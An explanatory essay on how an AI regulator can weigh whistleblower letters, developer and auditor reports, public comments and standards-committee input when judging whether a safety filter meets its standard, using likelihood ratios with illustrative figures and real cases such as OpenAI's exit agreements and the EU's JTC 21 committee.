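A correct detail is evidence of inside knowledge to the extent that an insider is more likely to get it right than an outsider. Suppose an anonymous letter says that the filter fails its standard, and the regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the writer works on the filter. The invented figures below show how confirming one detail in the letter would affect that estimate.

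| Detail that the regulator confirms | An insider gets it right | An outsider gets it right | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the author is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announced release date | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| The size of the testing team | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| The day next week when the developer will replace a test log | 80% | 2% | 40 | 91% |

An employee who knows the testing schedule may still make a false accusation, either out of a grudge or because they honestly misread a result. Suppose such accusations are right 70% of the time when they come from insiders and 20% of the time when they come from outsiders. Before any check, the regulator should put the chance that this one is right at 30%. After the author correctly predicts the replacement of the log, the chance rises to about 65%. Further details about schedules could never raise it above 70%, because they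 only show that the author has inside access.

To get past that limit, the regulator needs a detail that bears on the fault itself. If the letter says the developer left out runs 3 and 5, and the submitted runs are numbered 1, 2, 4 and 6, the gap supports the accusation whoever wrote the letter. The police in the Gates case had similar evidence. The Illinois courts objected that the police had confirmed only innocent activity, such as flying to Florida, but the Supreme Court answered that a tip can make innocent acts suspicious. Staying one night and then driving straight home is legal, but it fits a drug run about as well as a holiday.

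Unconfirmed details deserve much less credit than confirmed ones. A fabricator can invent run numbers as easily as an honest author can report them, although he risks someone checking them.

Checking a disclosure can also expose the whistleblower. If only three people knew about run 5 and the regulator asks the developer for it, the developer will know that the source is probably one of those three. The regulator can hide what it is looking for by asking for every run since January, or by timing the request to coincide with a routine inspection. It should do this even when the whistleblower is probably mistaken.

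### Grading source and information separately

Intelligence services face the same problem, and many of them use the Admiralty code, which rates each report's source with a letter and its content with a number. The defence and security world has used the code since the 1940s (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gives the scales that the US Army and NATO used at the time.

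| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true. The number depends on how probable the reported fact is, given everything else the evaluator knows. F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a grade, so they aren't the lowest grades on their scales. A first-time whistleblower gets an F, and an official who reads F as "worse than E" would treat her as less believable than a known liar.

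The regulator might initially grade an anonymous letter about missing runs F6. If it then finds a gap in the run numbers, it can raise the grade to F2 without learning anything about who wrote the letter. Officials can therefore use the code to record what happened in *Gates*, where the content became credible while the source stayed unknown.

Grading the source and the information separately works only if officials make two judgments. Samet describes a study of an army field exercise in which 87% of ratings were matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3, and most of them were B2. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' answers about half the time on the information grade, though much less often on the source grade. A flow chart of simple questions didn't improve their ratings.

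For his own study, Samet gave 37 army captains written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. He asked them, for instance, how likely a report with a given source grade was to have a given information grade. About a quarter treated the two grades as independent, while the rest expected them to go together closely. When the captains judged whether a report was true, its information grade influenced them much more than its source grade. Each captain gave fairly consistent probabilities for what the grades meant, but these differed widely between captains, so an officer who writes "usually reliable" can't know what his reader will understand. Samet had also excluded 12 other officers because their answers were incoherent, and the full group would probably have done worse.

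Careful raters' two grades should match to some extent, because reliable sources send more true reports, so B2 should be more common than B5. The matching does harm when an official copies one grade from the other. Suppose the employee's word has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a fault, so that her letter should raise the estimate of a fault from 50% to 80%. An official gives her a good source grade, then grades the information "probably true" only because she said it. A colleague who treats the two grades as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4 twice and arrives at 94%.

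The official can prevent this by writing next to the number what evidence supports it besides the source's own word. If there is no such evidence, the grade is 6.

Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the information, including the source's record. This would end the confusion about what the words mean, but it would hide why an official is doubtful, which affects her next step. If an unknown source reports something plausible, she should search the records, whereas if a usually reliable source reports something improbable, she should ask how the source knows.

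People also interpret mismatched grades, which pair a reliable source with doubtful information or the reverse, less consistently than matching ones. Kelly and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which small samples of intelligence analysts rated the accuracy of the same information twice. Their two ratings agreed better for matching codes, such as A1 and E5, than for A5 or E1. Whistleblowers' disclosures often get mismatched grades because many whistleblowers have no record as sources but hold good documents, so an office should have a second official grade those cases independently.

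### How often whistleblowers are right

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed 17% of them, more than the companies' auditors (10%) or the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). The employees had come across the evidence at work, whereas auditors and the commission had legal powers to look for it.

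This is good evidence that a regulator which ignored employees would miss a lot of fraud. But the sample contains only cases serious enough to have led to substantial lawsuits, so an employee who reported a fraud that never happened wouldn't appear in it. The study estimates how often an employee is the source when a fraud comes out, but a regulator can't use it to estimate how often employees who report fraud are right.

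NAVEX, which sells software for internal hotlines, has reported in recent years that its clients confirm a little over two in five of the reports they investigate, and a higher share when the reporter gives a name. Most of these reports concern matters such as harassment or expenses. The employer usually does the investigating, so "unconfirmed" covers false reports, true ones that nobody could prove, and perhaps true ones the employer did not want to confirm. Reports from named people may be confirmed more often simply because investigators can ask them questions.

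Neither source gives a rate that a regulator could apply to claims about AI safeguards. The regulator would have to keep its own record of which disclosures it confirmed, which it refuted and which it never resolved.

### What retaliation and rewards do to the evidence

Dyck and his co-authors found that in 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties because they had spoken up.

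Money, by contrast, encouraged employees to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets an American who knows of a fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. The government buys a great deal of health care, so the law applies to many frauds in that industry. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the reward.

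Rewards could also encourage false accusations. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested this by comparing parts of the United States whose courts were more or less favourable to whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Stronger financial incentives brought more lawsuits, and a larger share of them ended in settlements, whereas a flood of baseless lawsuits would have lowered that share. One reason may be that the Act pays whistleblowers only when the government recovers money, so a false accusation normally earns nothing. A scheme that paid for every tip would lack this safeguard.

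Retaliation changes how much a regulator can learn from a disclosure, because it affects who is willing to make one. Suppose that, across many companies, 100 employees know of a real fault and 900 wrongly suspect one.

| | Employees with a real fault who speak | Mistaken employees who speak | Share of disclosures that are right | Likelihood ratio of a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation is common | 10 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 67% | 18 |
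| The law protects them | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 36% | 5 |

When people lose their jobs for speaking up, mostly those who are very sure do it, so each disclosure is strong evidence. With legal protection, the share of correct disclosures falls from 67% to 36%. That doesn't show the law has failed, because the regulator now hears about 50 real faults instead of 10. However, the office also has 140 letters to check instead of 15, and without more staff it may check them badly.

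If an employee loses money or her career by speaking out, that is evidence that she believes what she says, but it doesn't show that she understood the test results.

### Rules for people who work on AI

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first American state law to protect whistleblowers at frontier AI developers specifically. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain people within the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law. A catastrophic risk is defined as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

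An employee who thinks the filter stops 97 requests in 100 instead of 99 might struggle to show that the difference poses a danger on that scale. Her case is clearer if the developer has publicly claimed 99, because the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The contract worker who labels test results is worse off, since she isn't the developer's employee and probably isn't responsible for managing risk. She would be better protected under the EU directive, which also covers contractors, subcontractors, former workers and job applicants, on the ground that they too have inside information and can suffer for sharing it.

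SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. This process could later give a regulator useful evidence. If the employee raised the missing runs internally in March, the company's own dated records will show what she said and who read it.

*Recital 172 Protection of whistleblowers* in the EU AI Act says that the whistleblower directive should apply to people who report breaches of the Act. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool that lets people exchange messages with the office anonymously. That deals with the main weakness of the call in *Florida v. J.L.*, because an official can write back and ask for a detail that only an insider would know, or for a prediction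 to test. The Commission said at the launch that the directive's protection for reports under the AI Act would begin on 2 August 2026, so anyone who used the tool before then had to rely more heavily on anonymity.

The United States has whistleblower laws for federal employees and for people who report securities fraud, but many dangerous acts by an AI company would fall outside both. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap for private-sector employees and contractors. As introduced, it would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security even where no other law forbids the conduct, and workers could not sign away its protection in an employment contract. An employee can't rely on a bill, so she should check whether Congress has passed it before she writes to anyone.

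### Confidentiality agreements and a disclosure about OpenAI

Employees often hesitate to report wrongdoing because they have signed confidentiality agreements. The 2012 Act stops US federal agencies from enforcing these agreements on their staff unless they include a set statement that they don't override the right to report wrongdoing. Private AI companies don't have to include that statement.

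Confidentiality and exit agreements also affect what a regulator can conclude when nobody complains. Suppose employees never complain about a filter that meets its standard. If a bad filter would lead someone to complain 60% of the time, silence raises a 50% estimate that the filter is good to 71%. If staff fear their contracts and would complain only 10% of the time, silence raises it to just 53%. A regulator should therefore ask developers for their standard agreements before treating silence as evidence that a filter is good.

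OpenAI's exit agreements became public through a whistleblower's disclosure. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign and said he expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to speak.

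Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly within a day or so. He confirmed that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and said it should never have been there. He added that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms.

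Days later, Piper published a second article, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). It reported that Altman's signature was on company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI these powers over equity.

An evaluator can treat each part of this exchange differently. Former employees had money at stake and some had fallen out with the company, but once a reporter had the documents, nobody had to take their word that the provision existed. Altman's confirmation went against OpenAI's interest, but by then a denial would have been easy to disprove, so it is weak evidence of his candour. His claim that the company never took back vested equity protects OpenAI's reputation. A regulator could check it by asking for the equity records of everyone who had left without signing.

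The hardest part to settle is whether he knew about the provision. The signature makes it more likely that he did, since people usually know what they sign. But chief executives sign long documents that lawyers have prepared, and some don't read them. Only messages or witnesses from 2023 could do much to settle the question, and OpenAI and the people who drafted the agreements would have most of that evidence.

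## Combining conflicting accounts and reaching a decision

A regulator usually has to decide before anyone hands over the messages or logs that would settle a dispute. In the filter case, the developer and the auditor say the filter meets its standard, and the employee says it doesn't. The regulator may know how much to trust each account on its own, but it still has to combine all three to reach a decision.

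### Three reports about one filter

Suppose the developer's "safe" has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. The employee's "unsafe" has a ratio of 4 against the claim. The auditor's "safe" has a ratio of 5 if she collected her own data, by drawing new requests and sending them through the filter. If she only read the developer's test log, the ratio is 1.2. The claim starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1:

auditor's own data: 1 × 3.5 × 5 ÷ 4 ≈ 4.4, or 81%

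developer's data: 1 × 3.5 × 1.2 ÷ 4 = 1.05, or 51%

The auditor could sign the same one-page letter in both cases. The figure would be 47% without an audit, so auditing the developer's log barely changes it.

Because the regulator has already counted the developer's report, it now needs to know how often the auditor confirms good and bad filters among those the developer has called safe. Suppose an auditor with her own data confirms 90% of the good filters and 18% of the bad ones, a ratio of 5. An auditor who reads the developer's log sees the same passes that the developer saw, or chose to show her. She confirms 96% of the good filters and 80% of the bad ones, a ratio of only 1.2.

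The regulator learns much more if the auditor reads the log and disagrees with the developer. The auditor does this for 4% of the good filters and 20% of the bad ones, so her disagreement is five times as likely when the filter is bad, and it lowers the final estimate that the filter is good to 15%. The regulator therefore shouldn't dismiss an audit of the developer's data before reading its conclusion.

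### When several reports are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that once you know whether the filter is good, learning what one source said tells you nothing about what another will say. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, define independent sources in this way. For the filter, the condition is:

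P(auditor says "safe" | good filter, developer says "safe") = P(auditor says "safe" | good filter)

The same must hold for bad filters. Two independent sources will still agree much of the time, because both respond to the same filter. The condition rules out other reasons for agreeing, such as shared data or a conversation beforehand.

The next table shows what happens as a second report becomes less independent. Both sources report a pass on the regulator's short test, with a ratio of 3, and the second source sometimes copies the first instead of running the test.

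| Chance that the second source copied the first | Ratio of the second report | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 90% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 81% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 76% |
| 100% | 1 | 75% |

A developer's safety case, its press release and a consultant's letter may all describe the same test. The regulator should trace each document to the observation behind it and count that observation once.

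Separate data don't guarantee independence either. If the developer and the auditor both run the prescribed test, and the test contains no requests in Polish, a filter that fails in Polish can pass both times. The auditor's ratio of 5 would then be too high. Hiring a second auditor to run the same test wouldn't help much, so the regulator needs a different test.

Officials who combine reports by instinct can also go wrong when a party they distrust agrees with one they trust. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 91 people to rate claims before and after hearing who had made them. One claim, made by either a professional baker or an oven salesperson on commission, was that an oven's constant temperature made it perfect for baking bread. Across six topics, support from the more reliable speakers raised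 ratings by 1.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while support from the less reliable ones lowered them by 0.7. An official who reacted this way would believe an auditor less because a developer they distrusted agreed with her, which is seldom reasonable even if the developer is dishonest.

### How far the result moves

The figures of 81% and 51% look more exact than they are, because officials had to estimate every number that went into them. A regulator can change one input at a time to see how much each affects the result.

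| What the regulator changes | Auditor used her own data | Auditor used the developer's data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 51% |
| Developer's ratio, from 2 to 5 | 71–86% | 38–60% |
| Employee's ratio, from 8 against to 2 against | 69–90% | 34–68% |
| Starting probability, from 30% to 70% | 65–91% | 31–71% |

Finding out which data the auditor used may take only one phone call, and it moves the estimate by 30 points, more than any single change in the table moves it from its starting figure.

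Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on how sure the regulator needs to be. Suppose that approving a bad filter would do four times as much harm as holding back a good one. Approval is then worthwhile only if the probability that the filter is good exceeds 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. If the auditor used the developer's data, no single change in the table raises the probability to 80%. Two officials who put the ratio for the developer's letter at 2 and at 5 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both would refuse approval for now.

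If the auditor used her own data, the estimate of 81% is barely above the required 80%, and any one of the changes could push it below. The regulator would do better to run its own short test on fresh requests than to refine the ratios. A pass would raise the estimate to 93% and a failure would lower it to 38%, so either result would settle the decision. If the auditor relied on the developer's log, a pass would raise the estimate only to 76%, so the regulator would need more evidence.

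### Competing stories

The calculation treats the parties as giving different answers to one question, but they often give different accounts of what happened. The employee may say managers left out two runs because the filter failed in both, while the developer says those runs tested an obsolete version.

In *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019), Neil, Fenton and colleagues suggest a way for courts to combine conflicting accounts. The judge keeps each side's story as a separate model, with its own account of what caused what. She decides how credible the sources are, judges how probable each story makes the facts, and gives more weight to the story that explains them better. She can then use those weights to average the two stories' conclusions.

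Suppose the regulator finds the two stories about the filter equally plausible. It thinks the filter has a 90% chance of being good if the developer's story is true and a 30% chance if the employee's is, so its estimate is 60%. It then obtains the version numbers of the missing runs from a backup that neither party controls. The chance that the numbers will show the current version is only 5% if the developer's story is true, but 80% if the employee's is. If they do show it, the probability that the employee's story is true rises to 94%, and the estimate for the filter falls to 34%. If they show an old version, the estimate rises to 80%.

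Neil and colleagues point out that parties partly fit their stories to the facts they already know, so a story's ability to explain those facts is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Facts that emerge later, such as under cross-examination, test the stories better. The averaging also assumes that the regulator's set of stories includes the true one. If someone left the runs out by accident, both parties are wrong about why, and a weighted average of their accounts won't reveal the real reason.

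### Answering comments without counting them

Public bodies usually handle conflicting submissions through procedures rather than by multiplying ratios. The American procedure for making rules is one of the best developed.

If a US federal agency wants to require every filter to stop 99 in 100 dangerous requests, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to publish the proposed rule, take public comments, consider the relevant points and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts also expect the agency to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, a duty the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The agency has little to answer if someone writes only "I don't trust this industry." But if a comment shows that the proposed test leaves out an entire language, the agency should explain why that is acceptable or change the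 test, whether the comment came from a company or a student.

The agency doesn't have to follow the majority. The *Commenter's Checklist* on Regulations.gov, where people submit comments, says that the process "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the public the same advice.

According to the Center for Progressive Reform, a 2017 proceeding on net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike) drew over 20 million comments. Free Press reports in *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* that New York's attorney general found the broadband industry had funded millions of them to create a false impression of opposition to the rules. Free Press campaigned for the rules, but readers can check its account against the attorney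 general's published report.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued guidance on such comments. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) distinguishes comments that arrive in large volumes, comments whose substance a computer generated, and comments submitted under the name of someone who didn't send them. It advises agencies to do the following:

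- Use software to group identical or nearly identical comments. An agency may display one example online, but any total it reports should include all the copies.
- Flag computer-generated comments where feasible, or store them separately, and note this in the public file.
- Let people whose names someone has misused ask for the comment's removal or for their names to come off it.
- Disclose in the final rule if the agency relied on a comment that it knew was computer-generated or falsely attributed.

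An agency can therefore use a good argument even when it is falsely attributed. But ACUS warns that false attribution may deceive an agency when the commenter claims to know a situation firsthand, or when identity matters for some other reason. For example, a forged letter can contain a sound criticism of the filter test, which the agency can check. But if the forger claims to have worked on the filter, the forgery removes the agency's only reason to believe what he says he saw.

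ACUS takes no position on whether agencies should consider how many people support each side. For a factual claim, the number of comments matters only if they contain separate observations. If 500 customers each attach a different dangerous request that got past the filter, the agency has 500 pieces of evidence, even if a campaign group gave them all the same covering letter. But 500 comments about one newspaper article are a single piece of evidence, even if each person writes in their own words. Software that groups comments by wording would get both cases wrong, so someone has to look at what each commenter observed.

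The number of comments may also matter when the agency asks how much risk people will accept, because their preferences are part of what it wants to know. The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* argues that individual comments are typically far more than yes-or-no votes because people give detailed reasons. It adds that borrowed wording is a poor reason to dismiss them when companies pay professionals to write theirs.

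Agencies seem to give more attention to organisations. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, Prasad found that the US Environmental Protection Agency referred to comments from groups 14 times and to comments from organised campaigns three times. It also referred to longer comments more often. This could be bias, but a campaign's form letters may repeat points that a group has already made in more detail.

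### Composing a committee

Standards bodies look closely at members' affiliations when they form a committee. The American National Standards Institute accredits organisations that write American standards, and its rules (ANSI, 2025) require each committee to seek a balance of interests. The committee must consider at least three categories of member: producers, users and people with a general interest. By ANSI's usual criteria, no category should make up more than a third of a committee that deals with safety. Consultants typically belong to their sponsor's category, and members must disclose funding that could affect their classification.

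Suppose a committee of 30 is writing the filter standard, and ten of its members work for developers. ANSI gives a two-thirds vote as an example of how to measure consensus. If everyone votes, those ten can neither pass a standard alone nor block one that the other 20 support. If five of the 20 don't vote, the remaining 15 are less than two-thirds of the 25 voters, so the ten can block the standard. Balanced membership therefore protects the committee only if the members take part.

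When someone objects to a draft, ANSI's rules require the committee to try to resolve the objection and tell the objector in writing what it decided and why. If the committee can't resolve it, it must report the dispute to all its members, who may then change their votes, and the objector can appeal on procedural grounds. ANSI considers people's interests when choosing who sits on the committee, but it settles disputes by the reasons given and doesn't tell members to discount an objection because a producer made it.

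This arrangement suits a committee whose members can check one another's reasons. Even with a balanced membership, the committee still has to decide whether to believe a developer who says that 99 in 100 can't be achieved.

A proposal in the European Union would go further and bar suppliers that the European Commission considers "high-risk" from work on cybersecurity standards that it requests, according to Help Net Security's *EU cybersecurity standards are at risk if supplier ban passes* (2026). ETSI, a European standards body, objects that restrictions should be proportionate and decided case by case, and that the suppliers could still shape the international versions of the same standards. In a similar American dispute in 2019, ANSI argued that a standard's global relevance depends on how it was developed, not on which entity developed it. That argument is persuasive as long as other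 members can find a weakness that a hostile participant has slipped into a draft, which they sometimes can't do in cybersecurity.

### The committee behind the AI Act's standards

The EU's AI Act states in general terms what high-risk AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the detail to standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first standard the Commission cited was EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management.

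Nobody outside the committee knows exactly who sits on it. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, used mostly LinkedIn to identify 143 people who appeared to take part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55%. Academia and think tanks accounted for 16%, and civil society for 9%. The Commission put the real membership at over 200. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who lists their membership online, but consultants looking for clients have more reason to advertise it than civil servants do.

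The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the European Commission (2026) replied in February. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an earlier written answer in which the Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority. The two counts may differ because of who responded to the questionnaire, or because some "independents" are consultants. Outsiders can't tell, because the results are on a platform for committee members and the Commission says it has no official data on affiliations.

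WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) supports the critics. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, has taken part in the committee since March 2026 and says the attendees are overwhelmingly company representatives. It wants more civil society participation, so it has an interest too, but it has seen some of the meetings.

Counting how many members hold a view may also miss connections between them. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, as if they had reached a consensus, when "they all have the same line manager". At meetings, participants learn only a speaker's name and country. This hides the dependence between the seven opinions, even though it may seem to help participants judge arguments on merit. If members knew that all seven people came from one company, they could count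 their opinions as one.

The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that drafting needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It says that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards drafting would exclude everyone who provides AI systems. This is a fair objection to banning members with conflicts of interest, but a committee can require them to name their employers and clients without excluding anybody.

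Before citing a standard, European Commission officials also check whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. They reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems. Members of the public can also comment, even if they don't belong to a national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

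A committee's membership can affect which objections are raised, even when the objections can be checked without knowing who made them. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management. An expert on the committee said that nobody in the international group that wrote the standard had challenged its definition of risk. Some members of JTC 21 objected that the standard dealt with risks to an organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts, and the Commission agreed that the standard was unsuitable.

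The Ombudsman's inquiry was still open in late June 2026. In October, the Commission proposed strengthening standards bodies' duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană propune modernizarea standardizării europene, piatră de temelie a pieței unice*. It also proposed new transparency requirements.

### A record of the decision

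A regulator can adopt ANSI's practice of answering in writing for its own decisions. For each argument, its officials would record their reply, what they verified, and whether the argument's source changed the weight they gave it. An entry about the source's effect needs a reason that someone else could dispute, so "not credible" isn't enough.

| Argument | Reply | What the regulator verified | Effect of the source |
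|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: the filter meets the standard | Employee: it doesn't | Nothing yet | Ratio of 3.5 instead of the 5.7 for a disinterested source, because the developer gains from approval |
| Auditor: the filter meets the standard | Employee: the log was incomplete | The auditor's working papers, which show that she used only the developer's log | Ratio of 1.2 instead of 5, because her report mostly repeats the developer's |
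| Employee: the filter fails, and two runs are missing | Developer: those runs tested an old version | Nothing yet; staff have asked for the version numbers | Ratio of 4 against instead of 5.7, because she may hold a grudge |
| Member of the public: the test has no requests in Polish | Developer: few customers write in Polish | The list of requests, which contains none | None, because anyone can read the list |

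With these weights the estimate is 51%, so the regulator withholds approval for now. The developer can see from the record that it would help to supply the version numbers or let the auditor draw her own requests.

The record mustn't identify the employee, and even a row without her name could do so. The regulator can keep her row in a confidential file and put the question about the runs to the developer as its own. The developer can then answer the accusation but can't challenge the weight given to the accuser, which makes the process less fair. To limit this unfairness, a second official who took no part in the case could review the confidential file.

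An official might also reach a decision first and then choose ratios that justify it. To make this harder, she should record each ratio before anyone multiplies them, and date any later change. The regulator can then compare its estimates with what happened after release. If only half of the filters it gave around an 80% chance of being good turn out to be good, it has been trusting someone's claims too much, and the record will help it find out whose.
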